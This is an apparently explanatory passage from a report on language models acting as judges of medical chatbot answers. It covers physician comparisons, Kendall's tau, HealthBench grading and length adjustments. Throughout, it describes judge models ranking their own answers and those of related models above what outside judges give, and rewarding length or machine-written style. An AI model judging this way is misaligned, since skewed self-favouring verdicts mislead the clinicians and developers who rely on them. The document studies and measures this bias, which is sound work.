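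The researchers summarised the verdicts as a *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. If system A wins 50 of 100 comparisons with system B, loses 30 and ties 20, its win difference is +20 percentage points. It would also score +20 with 20 wins, no losses and 80 ties, so the measure doesn't show how often physicians saw no difference. To rank four systems, the researchers averaged each system's win differences against the other three. A system that is 20 and 40 points ahead of two rivals and 30 points behind the third scores +10.

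These are the results from physicians who saw only the text:

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | -2.1 | -1.5 | -21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | -13.7 | -19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | -2.7 | -14.1 | -22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | -8.6 | -18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | -3.8 | -30.2 |

OpenEvidence came first on every dimension, by much more than chance would explain. The order of Gemini and Claude is less certain. Their accuracy scores are 0.6 points apart, each with a margin of error of about 8 points.

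### The judges' rankings

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the same pairs, again without seeing the systems' names. The researchers compared the models' rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings order each pair of items. Four systems form six pairs, so tau can take only seven values: -1, -0.67, -0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A ranking that matches the physicians' except for two swapped neighbours scores 0.67. A random ranking scores 0.67 or higher one time in six, so a high tau on a single dimension is weak evidence of agreement.

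Tau can also be low when the judge picks the right winner. Suppose physicians rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them W, Z, Y, X. The judge orders the three pairs that include W correctly and the other three wrongly, so tau is (3 - 3) / 6 = 0.

Averaging over the five dimensions makes the measure less coarse. There are then 30 pairs in all, and the published averages correspond to these counts:

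| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | -0.200 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Panel of all three | -0.067 | 14 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0 | 15 |

GPT-5.5 and the panel agreed with physicians no better than chance. If the dimensions were independent, a judge that ranked at random would average between -0.2 and +0.2 about 70% of the time. The panel, which combined the judges, agreed with physicians less than Claude or Gemini did alone.

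The general agreement on the best system also has exceptions. As the W, X, Y, Z example shows, a judge that picks the physicians' winner cannot have a tau below zero. GPT-5.5 and the panel have negative average taus, so each must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one dimension.

Even Gemini got many of its correct pairs from the easy part of the task, ranking OpenEvidence first. If it did so on all five dimensions, that accounts for 15 of its 22 correct pairs. It would then have ordered the general-purpose models as physicians did in only 7 of 15 pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

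Self-preference is one possible explanation for this order of judges. Physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last, so a GPT-5.5 judge that favours its own answers would depart furthest from their ranking. A Gemini judge that did the same would depart less, because physicians often ranked Gemini's answers second. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all eight judges tested on the same questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

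The model judges also gave more extreme verdicts than the physicians. This may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the judges to use the full scale and to call a tie only when they could not tell the answers apart.

### How much the physicians agreed

The physicians are an imperfect standard too. When two of them rated the same pair, their kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability, even though ratings one step apart on the five-point scale counted as agreement. Verifiability may have been especially hard to rate because most of the physicians saw no citations.

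An average can be reliable even when individual verdicts are noisy. To check this, the researchers recalculated the margins of error by resampling physicians instead of questions, which would have shown if the result depended on a few unusual graders. In a second check, they counted only "much better" as a win. OpenEvidence's lead shrank to between 10 and 20 points but remained statistically significant on every dimension.

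The lower ranks are less stable, as the study's comparisons between groups of physicians show. Physicians who saw citations and those who did not ranked 25 of the 30 pairs the same way, a tau of 0.67. Physicians who used OpenEvidence and those who had never had an account also agreed on 25 pairs. In both comparisons, the five pairs they disagreed on contained only general-purpose models.

Gemini's 22 is therefore not far below the agreement between two groups of physicians, and with so few systems the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's 12 and the panel's 14 are much further below it. The study gives good reason to distrust the GPT-5.5 and panel rankings, but it doesn't show that every model judge is much worse than a physician.

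### Length and prompting

GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter than the ones they competed with, which probably hurt them. The researchers split the comparisons by whether a system's answer was the longer or the shorter of the two:

| System and dimension | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, accuracy | +2.1 | -23.2 |
| GPT-5.5, completeness | +29.2 | -41.4 |
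| OpenEvidence, accuracy | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| OpenEvidence, completeness | +54.6 | +12.1 |

OpenEvidence was ahead in both cases, so length alone doesn't explain its lead. GPT-5.5's last place is harder to interpret because its longer answers may have contained more useful information, or physicians may have preferred length itself, and the split cannot separate these explanations.

Length also makes the agreement between judges and physicians harder to interpret. They agreed most on completeness, where both tended to favour the longer answer. Longer answers are often more complete, but a judge that only counted words would also have agreed with the physicians fairly often.

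The judges worked under poor conditions, with no example verdicts, minimal reasoning, and all five verdicts returned at once without explanation. The researchers did not present this as the best that model judges can do, and concluded that judges need substantial tuning and validation before anyone relies on them. Adding examples might not be enough, since examples barely helped o3-mini and slightly hurt GPT-4o when Croxford and colleagues tried them on record summaries.

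Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested a more thorough kind of tuning. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to grade AI-written second opinions on difficult cases on a scale from 0 to 3. An automated search rewrote the judge's instructions for each criterion to bring its scores closer to those of six physicians. On cases the search had not used, the judge's average error was 0.78 points, compared with 0.86 without added instructions.

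The gains were uneven. Compared with the search's starting prompts, the error for treatment and management plans fell from 0.89 to 0.50, but the error for safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07, and the error for the final conclusion stayed at 1.67. Scoring every conclusion 1.5 would give an error of at most 1.5, so the tuned judge was of little use on that criterion, although penalties built into the error measure may exaggerate the problem.

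### OpenEvidence's role and a contrary result

OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in the outcome. It helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors worked for the company, and they set the analysis plan in advance. The statistician who ran the analysis did not know which system was which, and the team released the questions, answers and ratings.

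The choice of physicians could still have favoured OpenEvidence. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, only 1.2% completed the survey, and just over half of those were active users of its tool. Users rated it more favourably than non-users, with a win difference on accuracy of +33.8 compared with +22.6, but both groups put it first on every dimension. It also came first on 187 questions from HealthBench, though with a smaller lead on accuracy (+14.1). These checks make it unlikely that loyal users alone produced the result. However, physicians may bring OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well, and the HealthBench questions only partly address this.

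Another study published the same month found the opposite. As Spichak reports, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models scored higher both on 500 standard test questions graded by a panel of three models and on 100 real clinical questions graded by physicians. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study and says the team made the required disclosures.

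The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Oermann's questions came from a ChatGPT system used within an organisation, and the 12 physicians, all from one institution, scored each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. The 149 physicians in the Real-POCQi study came from 36 states. Which system physicians prefer seems to depend on the questions and on who grades the answers, so a model judge that picks the physicians' winner in one study could miss it in another.

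### Other comparisons with physicians

Shi and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between physicians and models. *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* used a larger group of more than 400 physicians and compared their ratings with those of matched AI evaluators on real, anonymised cases from several medical centres. Bokov and colleagues describe the difference as substantial and recommend checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, since a judge that agrees with physicians on factual completeness may not agree with them on treatment or safety.

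Agreement with physicians also varies between tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight judges on five clinical tasks, and none matched the level of agreement between physicians on all five. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 91% agreement with physicians, compared with 88% between physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 reached 28% to 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% and physicians 67%.

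A judge's bias can also change direction. GPT-5 scored the landmark cases 15 points lower than physicians did, yet it was the most generous of the three commercial judges on case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Raising its scores by 15 points would correct the average on the landmark cases but make it grade the case conferences too generously.

A model judge can agree closely with physicians when the task is clearly defined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). The judge and the physicians used the same classification scheme, which leaves less room for personal preference than asking which of two answers is more useful. The material also differed, so the scheme may not be the only reason for the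 high agreement.

### What the judges alone would have suggested

A hospital that relied only on the judges in the Real-POCQi study would probably have identified OpenEvidence as the system physicians liked best. But if OpenEvidence was unavailable or too expensive, the hospital could have chosen badly among the general-purpose models. Physicians who saw only the text put GPT-5.5 last on every dimension, and a GPT-5.5 judge or the panel would not have reliably shown this. The judges' extreme verdicts could also have made small differences look large enough to justify switching systems.

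A developer would find it harder to test a new version of a model against the old one, because the two are likely to be closer in quality than OpenEvidence and its rivals were, and the judges were least reliable when the systems were close. If the new version also writes longer answers, a higher win rate might reflect only their length. The panel would not have been a safe check, since it ranked the systems no better than chance.

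## Model judges rank their own answers and longer answers higher

The Real-POCQi study did not establish whether its GPT-5.5 judge disagreed so much with the physicians because it favoured its own answers. Ansari and colleagues tested for self-preference directly, using the same 620 questions and mostly newer models. Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Longer answers also tended to rank higher. Neither pattern is necessarily a bias, since a model's own answer may be better and a longer answer may contain more information.

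### Eight models as authors and judges

The researchers chose two models from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the open models Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered every question in the role of a specialist, which gave 4,960 answers. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, including its own, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them.

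The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on the five dimensions from the Real-POCQi study. It also ranked the eight answers from best to worst, without ties. The instructions asked it to rank by overall clinical judgment, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

In a second experiment, the same models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations based on published teaching cases. Mistral Small 3.1, which is unrelated to any of the judges, always played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four per side, and the judges ranked the models after two, four, six and eight turns.

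### Keeping the answer fixed

Self-preference can be measured by win rate, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own, but this mixes the quality of the answers with the judge's bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, which may partly reflect their quality, since the other judges also put Opus near the top. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competition, but this does not rule out self-preference, because the other judges put those answers last on average.

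Ansari and colleagues' main measure, *Answer Rank Bias*, keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges - rank from the author's own judge

First place is rank 1, so a positive value means the judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol answers the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the seven outside judges rank its answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. If Sol ranks the answer second, the bias is 5 - 2 = +3. If Sol also ranks it fifth, the bias is 0. The bias is also 0 when every judge ranks an excellent answer first, so writing good answers does not in itself raise a model's score on this measure.

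| Judge | Win rate of own answers | Average rank from own judge | Average rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
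| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The two columns of average ranks follow from the published win rates and biases. Sol's answers lose 10.5% of their comparisons with seven competitors, or about 0.7 per question, so their average rank is 1.7.

Across all judges, the bias averaged +1.22 places out of a possible seven, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Medical specialty made little difference: the average ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and chance could explain that spread. The choice of judge mattered far more. The two GPT models had the largest biases, which is a concern for medical research because most judges there are GPT models.

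The differences between judges are hard to interpret because an answer already ranked near the top has little room to rise. Outside judges ranked Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and it did so almost every time. Sol could raise its own answers by 3.7 places and raised them by 2.9. The smaller figure for Opus therefore doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol.

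### Who was right

Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so nobody yet knows which judges were right. When Sol ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fifth, physicians might agree with Sol's ranking. The other judges are biased too, since each raises its own answer and lowers the rest.

Still, the judges as a group overrate their own answers by about 1.1 places, whatever the correct order is. The eight ranks in the third column average 3.4, but they would average 4.5, the mean of the ranks 1 to 8, if every judge placed its own answer correctly. Physicians could show which judges overrate themselves, and by how much.

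The bias can also distort a judge panel's ranking. With all eight judges voting, Sol's answers came fourth overall, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5's. Without each model's votes on its own answers, Sol falls to fifth, behind Sonnet and almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Excluding these votes requires no extra grading, but it leaves in the votes of related models.

### A harsh scorer that ranks itself high

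Bias measured by score can differ from bias measured by rank. Ansari and colleagues also calculated an *Answer Score Bias*, the score a model gives its own answer minus the average score outside judges give it. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Terra was the harshest of the eight judges on its own answers (-0.75 on the five-point scale), but by rank it had the second-largest bias in its own favour (+2.22).

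Terra can score its own answers lower than the outside judges do and still rank them higher, if it scores every model's answers severely. On average, Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 and the outside judges gave them about 4.4. Suppose that for one question Terra gives its own answer 3.7 and every other answer 3.5 or less, while the outside judges give Terra's answer 4.4 and three of the others 4.5 or more. Terra then ranks its own answer first and the outside judges rank it fourth, even though Terra's score for it is 0.7 points lower than theirs. Terra's rankings also did not have to match its scores.

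Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with the most generous scores for its own answers (+0.67) but a smaller bias in rank (+1.24). Opus hardly inflated its own scores (+0.02). Raw scores are an unreliable measure of self-preference because they depend on how a judge uses the scale as well as what it prefers. Correcting Terra's -0.75 by raising its scores for its own answers by that amount would strengthen the favouritism seen in its ranks.

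### Consultations and related models

Self-preference was about half as large in the simulated consultations. The average bias was +0.57 places after two turns, +0.53 after four, +0.62 after six and +0.61 after eight, with no clear trend. Sol again had the largest average bias, at +0.89, far below its +2.94 on single questions. The bias may be smaller because dialogue gives models less opportunity to use their characteristic headings, structure and citations, although the study did not test this.

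In the consultations, a model's win rate as a judge of its own work could fall sharply while its bias persisted. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first of the eight models after two turns and last after eight turns, and its win rate when judging its own work fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive, at +0.62 after two turns and +0.41 after eight.

Judges appear to favour answers from related models nearly as much as their own. On the single questions, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate the preference for a related model. By a rough estimate from the published averages, the family figure would be about 0.6 if judges favoured only their own answers. The observed 1.27 implies that they rank a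 sibling's answer roughly 1.2 places higher than unrelated judges do, compared with 1.4 for their own. Having Terra judge Sol would therefore be a weak safeguard against self-preference.

### Adjusting for position and revealing the authors

The researchers first corrected for the order of the answers by estimating how much each place in the list raised or lowered an answer's rank and subtracting that effect. The average bias stayed at +1.22, as expected when the order is random.

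The researchers also repeated the judging on 200 questions with every answer labelled with its author's name. The judges' bias towards their own answers fell by 0.094 places, or about 8%, from +1.24 to +1.15. It should have grown if they favoured themselves by name. Only the reduction for Opus remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for testing eight judges.

Hiding the authors' names is still sensible, but it cannot remove a preference that appears even when the names are hidden. The judges may be responding to style instead. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing well, so a judge could favour its own answer without recognising who wrote it.

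### Whether a better rubric would help

In another test, the judges ranked answers to 100 questions on overall quality, without a rubric. The bias was +1.26, almost the same as with the rubric. Ansari and colleagues conclude, partly from this result, that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

The test is too narrow for that conclusion. The rubric consisted of five broad questions, such as how factually accurate the response was, which left nearly all of the judgment to the model. The ranking also did not have to follow the rubric scores. The judges ordered 91.5% of pairs the same way with and without the rubric, so it seems to have had little influence on the rankings. Removing it shows that this rubric did not reduce self-preference, but not whether a more specific or more binding one would.

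Other studies suggest that the format does matter. Pombal and colleagues found that yes-or-no criteria, which the next section covers, reduced self-preference without removing it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the judge choose the better of two answers separately on five broad dimensions: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most dimensions won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four models with a strong bias.

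Much of that gain came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three averaged a reduction of at most about 19%. The study used general rather than medical questions, and none of the four models was a GPT model. Still, the result shows that rubric design can help. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict helped less and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

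More detailed rubrics do not always help, though. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had six open models score German clinical summaries. Adding detailed rules for each criterion increased the average error against experts for all six models, while adding examples of expert ratings reduced it for three. When the models compared pairs of discharge summaries, examples improved accuracy for all six, but the gain was statistically significant for only two. The study measured agreement with experts, not self-preference, but it shows that a rubric needs testing before anyone assumes it helps.

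### Favouritism or ignorance

A model judge may also overrate its own answer because it lacks the information to detect the error, as in the earlier example of the outdated dose. It would then accept the same error from any author, so the overrating would not show a preference for its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a test that separates the two. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured again:

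self-preference = probability of a vote for its own worse answer - probability of a vote for another model's worse answer

On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34%. The 20-point difference is its self-preference. GPT-4 showed the reverse on one set of news summaries, with probabilities of 49% for its own inferior summaries and 67% for other models' inferior summaries, but this result rests on only 59 cases.

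Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. On average, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining 10.4% was concentrated in certain models and tasks. Larger Qwen models, for instance, often kept a clear preference for their own answers.

Answer Rank Bias does not include this control. If Sol recommends a treatment that the other models would not, Sol will rank its own answer high and the others will rank it low, even without favouritism. Researchers could test for this by having Sol judge another model's answer that makes the same recommendation. The 89.6% figure probably does not carry over to Ansari's judges, because the models Roytburg and colleagues tested were mostly older and smaller. The Qwen results also fit a simple version of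 the ignorance explanation poorly. The weakest models should make the most mistakes they cannot detect, yet the two Qwen models were among the less biased judges.

Whether a judge overrates an answer because of its style or because of a gap in the judge's knowledge makes little difference to a hospital choosing a system, since an inferior answer gets too much credit either way. The cause matters more for correcting the bias, because a physician's reference answer may do little about a style preference, while a knowledge gap may largely remain even with an unrelated model as judge.

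### Separating quality from favouritism statistically

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as a judge's score for its own answer minus an independent "gold" judgment of the same answer. Subtracting the gold judgment accounts for quality, so a model that rates its own good answers highly is not counted as biased. However, a judge that is lenient towards all answers would also appear to prefer its own.

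Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form:

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. The slope shows how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. In the researchers' illustration, which leaves out leniency and family preference, the slope is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge and another model each write an answer that humans score 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

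The researchers applied the method to 5,364 answers by nine models, with three human raters for each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no larger. Researchers can subtract the estimated bias from later scores if the new answers resemble those used to estimate it.

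If the human scores are noisy, the regression corrects too little for quality, and a model whose answers are better will seem to overrate them. This is a particular concern in medicine, where physicians often disagree, so researchers would need several ratings per answer.

Yang and colleagues avoid human scores by comparing answers of equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it chose that answer both times. As judge, LongCat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. In pairs where neither answer was its own, it chose the answer that the researchers had designated in advance in 43.4% of cases. The difference, 30.7 percentage points, is its self-preference.

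This subtraction corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest, because it does not remove a preference for length or style. When the judge compares other models' answers, the designated answer is as likely to be the shorter as the longer, so a preference for long answers averages out. If the judge's own answers are consistently long, that preference does not average out, and the judge would still appear to favour its own answers.

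Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself (-22.9 points), whereas its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself in Ansari's study. The two studies used different models, questions and standards of quality, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Medical results vary too. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports only modest score inflation within model families, which looked more like general leniency than favouritism. A study of South African hospital diagnoses, covered in a later section, found no self-preference. Ansari's unanimous result is strong evidence about those eight models on that task, but it does not show that every medical judge favours itself.

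### A preference for machine-written text

Model judges can also favour text by language models in general. In *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026), 71 human experts and six models evaluated each other's written answers. The models strongly preferred machine-written answers, although neither group could reliably identify them. Unlike the experts, the models gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary.

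Pakull and colleagues found a similar preference in the German discharge summaries. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, and rated the rest as ties. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with example ratings in its prompt, chose the human-written summary in 66.3% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.7%.

A Qwen model wrote the machine versions and was also one of the judges, so self-preference may have contributed. But other judges favored the machine versions more strongly than Qwen did, so Pakull and colleagues attribute most of the effect to features common to text written by language models. Such a preference would not show up in Ansari's study, because every answer there came from a model, but it could make a chatbot look better than a physician in a direct comparison.

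### Longer answers rank higher

Length is one such feature. In Ansari's study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more, after the researchers adjusted for the question, the judge, and the answer's author and position. In the consultations, an answer twice as long ranked 1.66 places higher after two turns and 2.7 to 3.0 places higher after four or more.

These figures come from answers as the models wrote them, so they do not separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired answers with the wrong questions. Long answers still scored high, but short ones did not. If a long answer about ibuprofen scores well on a question about prediabetes, its medical content cannot be the reason.

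They also used steering, which changes a model's internal activity along a direction associated with some property, in this case verbosity. This identified verbosity as a major cause of the judges' preference for machine-written answers.

Judges also reward completeness. Soumik compared complete answers with versions cut off partway, and all five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. In Soumik's padding test, Llama and the Gemini models also rewarded filler, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did not.

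The rare-disease study, by contrast, found only weak correlations between length and score. Its analysis was exploratory and did not vary length separately from content, so it is weaker evidence than the padding and mismatching tests. Still, it suggests that the strength of the effect depends on the judge and the material.

Length probably does not explain the self-preference in Ansari's study. Every judge ranked the same text, so a shared preference for length would cancel out. Length would matter only if a judge favored it more than the others did and also wrote longer answers. The evidence is mixed. With each doubling of length, self-preference fell by 0.54 places on the single questions but rose by 0.24 to 0.33 places in the consultations. The fall may partly reflect the fact that every judge already ranked longer answers high, which left little room for a judge to rank its own even higher.

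### Correcting for length

*Length matching* compares only answers of similar length, for example those within 10% of each other. It is easy to understand, but it discards data and the remaining answers may be unusual. If one system typically writes 150 words and another 400, the matched pairs will consist of the first system's longest answers and the second's shortest, which are weak evidence of how the two normally perform.

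*Regression adjustment* keeps all the answers. Researchers estimate how much the score rises with length and remove that amount:

adjusted score = score - slope × (length - reference length)

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses an adjustment of this kind for its open-ended clinical scenarios. It estimates the slope by comparing scores and lengths under different verbosity conditions. For standardised scenarios, the reference length is 1,151 characters, the median for the ten models' default responses. If the slope were 0.5 points per 1,000 characters, a response of 2,151 characters would lose 0.5 points and one of 651 characters would gain 0.25. Responses with a safety-critical error stay at zero, so a dangerous answer cannot gain points for being short.

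The adjustment can also remove credit for real completeness. Suppose one reply to the warfarin question only warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. A longer one gives the same warning, suggests a safer painkiller and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. Physicians give the replies 3 and 5, and so does the judge. If the researchers estimate the slope from pairs like this one, they will attribute the whole two-point difference to length and adjust both scores to 4, so the judge's scores will no longer match the physicians'.

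Physician ratings can reduce this risk. Researchers can add length to Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, which then estimates how much a judge rewards length beyond what the physician ratings justify. In the warfarin example that estimate is zero, so the scores would not change. If physicians gave a padded reply 3 and the judge gave it 4, the regression would tend to attribute the extra point to length.

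When Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this with their general questions, the link between length and the judges' scores effectively disappeared. The judges had favored longer answers no more than the human scores justified. The researchers' estimates of self-preference hardly changed.

This correction assumes that human raters judge length correctly. That may be reasonable when physicians value the extra detail, but they could also prefer length for its own sake, and the Real-POCQi comparisons could not rule that out. Researchers could test for this by having physicians rate padded and unpadded versions of the same answer, as Soumik did with model judges.

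## HealthBench: grading by yes-or-no criteria

The judges in Ansari's study had only five broad questions to guide them. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote specific criteria for each conversation, and the judge decides only whether an answer meets each one. Even with these criteria, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100.

### From a conversation to a score

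HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health worker. Models wrote most of them, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test that builds on the same idea. The model under test writes the next reply. To grade these replies, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive points for something a good reply should do or negative points for something it should not.

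According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government-maintained version of the test, 39% of the criteria cover completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication quality and 4% following instructions.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, then returns a short explanation and a verdict of "met" or "not met". It does not see the points. A program adds up the points and calculates the score:

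score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for knee pain. The reply is: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it raises your risk of serious bleeding. Acetaminophen is usually safer, but regular use can raise your INR." (The INR is a measure of how slowly blood clots.) The criteria and verdicts might be:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
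|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | No | 0 |
| Asks whether the knee pain followed an injury | +4 | No | 0 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | -10 | No | 0 |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | -3 | Yes | -3 |

The reply earns 13 of 25 possible points, a score of 0.52. If the judge too leniently counted "serious bleeding" as a list of signs, the score would rise to 0.72. If it overlooked the unexplained "INR", the score would be 0.64. A reply that only recommended ibuprofen would score -10 / 25 = -0.40.

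Points earned on some criteria can offset penalties on others, so a reply that called ibuprofen safe but met the second, third and fourth criteria would still score (15 - 10) / 25 = 0.20. *ClinConsensus* instead sets a threshold for how many of a case's 30 criteria a reply must cover.

Negative criteria are also awkward to grade, because the right verdict on a good reply is "not met". The judge's instructions include examples of this, such as answering "not met" when the criterion is that a reply is too wordy and the reply is concise.

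### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using *macro F1*. This measure first calculates an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases where both say "met" / (cases where the judge does + cases where the physician does)

The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the earlier example of 100 replies, the judge and the physician agreed on 90 acceptable replies but on none of the unacceptable ones. The F1 is 180 / 190 = 0.95 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", so macro F1 is only 0.47 despite 90% raw agreement.

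GPT-4.1's macro F1 with physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and the physicians' macro F1 with each other ranged from 0.569 to 0.730. This similarity is the main argument for trusting the grader, but neither range is high. If half of the criteria are met and errors are equally common in both directions, macro F1 equals raw agreement. A score of 0.706 would then mean agreement on about 71% of verdicts, compared with 50% from tossing a coin.

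Similar ranges also don't show that the grader matches physicians on every kind of criterion, since it could be at the bottom of its range where physicians are at the top of theirs. The comparison covered only 34 general criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, not the thousands written for single conversations. A criterion written for one conversation, such as "Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care", may be easier or harder to grade than those 34.

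Macro F1 also doesn't show which models' answers a judge misgrades. Pombal and colleagues ran several judges on OpenAI's validation set, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 0.64 for agreement with physicians. But by their main measure, GPT-5 favoured its own answers, while Maverick was stricter with its own than with other models'.

### Newer graders and adjusted scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced an updated implementation of HealthBench and recalculated the scores of older models, but it does not specify whether GPT-4.1 is still the grader. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not safely comparable. HealthBench Professional, a newer test of 525 conversations with clinicians, uses GPT-5.4 as its grader.

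The UK version of the test shows how much a grader can matter. Its default judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model:

| Model under test | Score published by OpenAI | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 46.6 |
| o1 | 42 | 39.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 38.7 |
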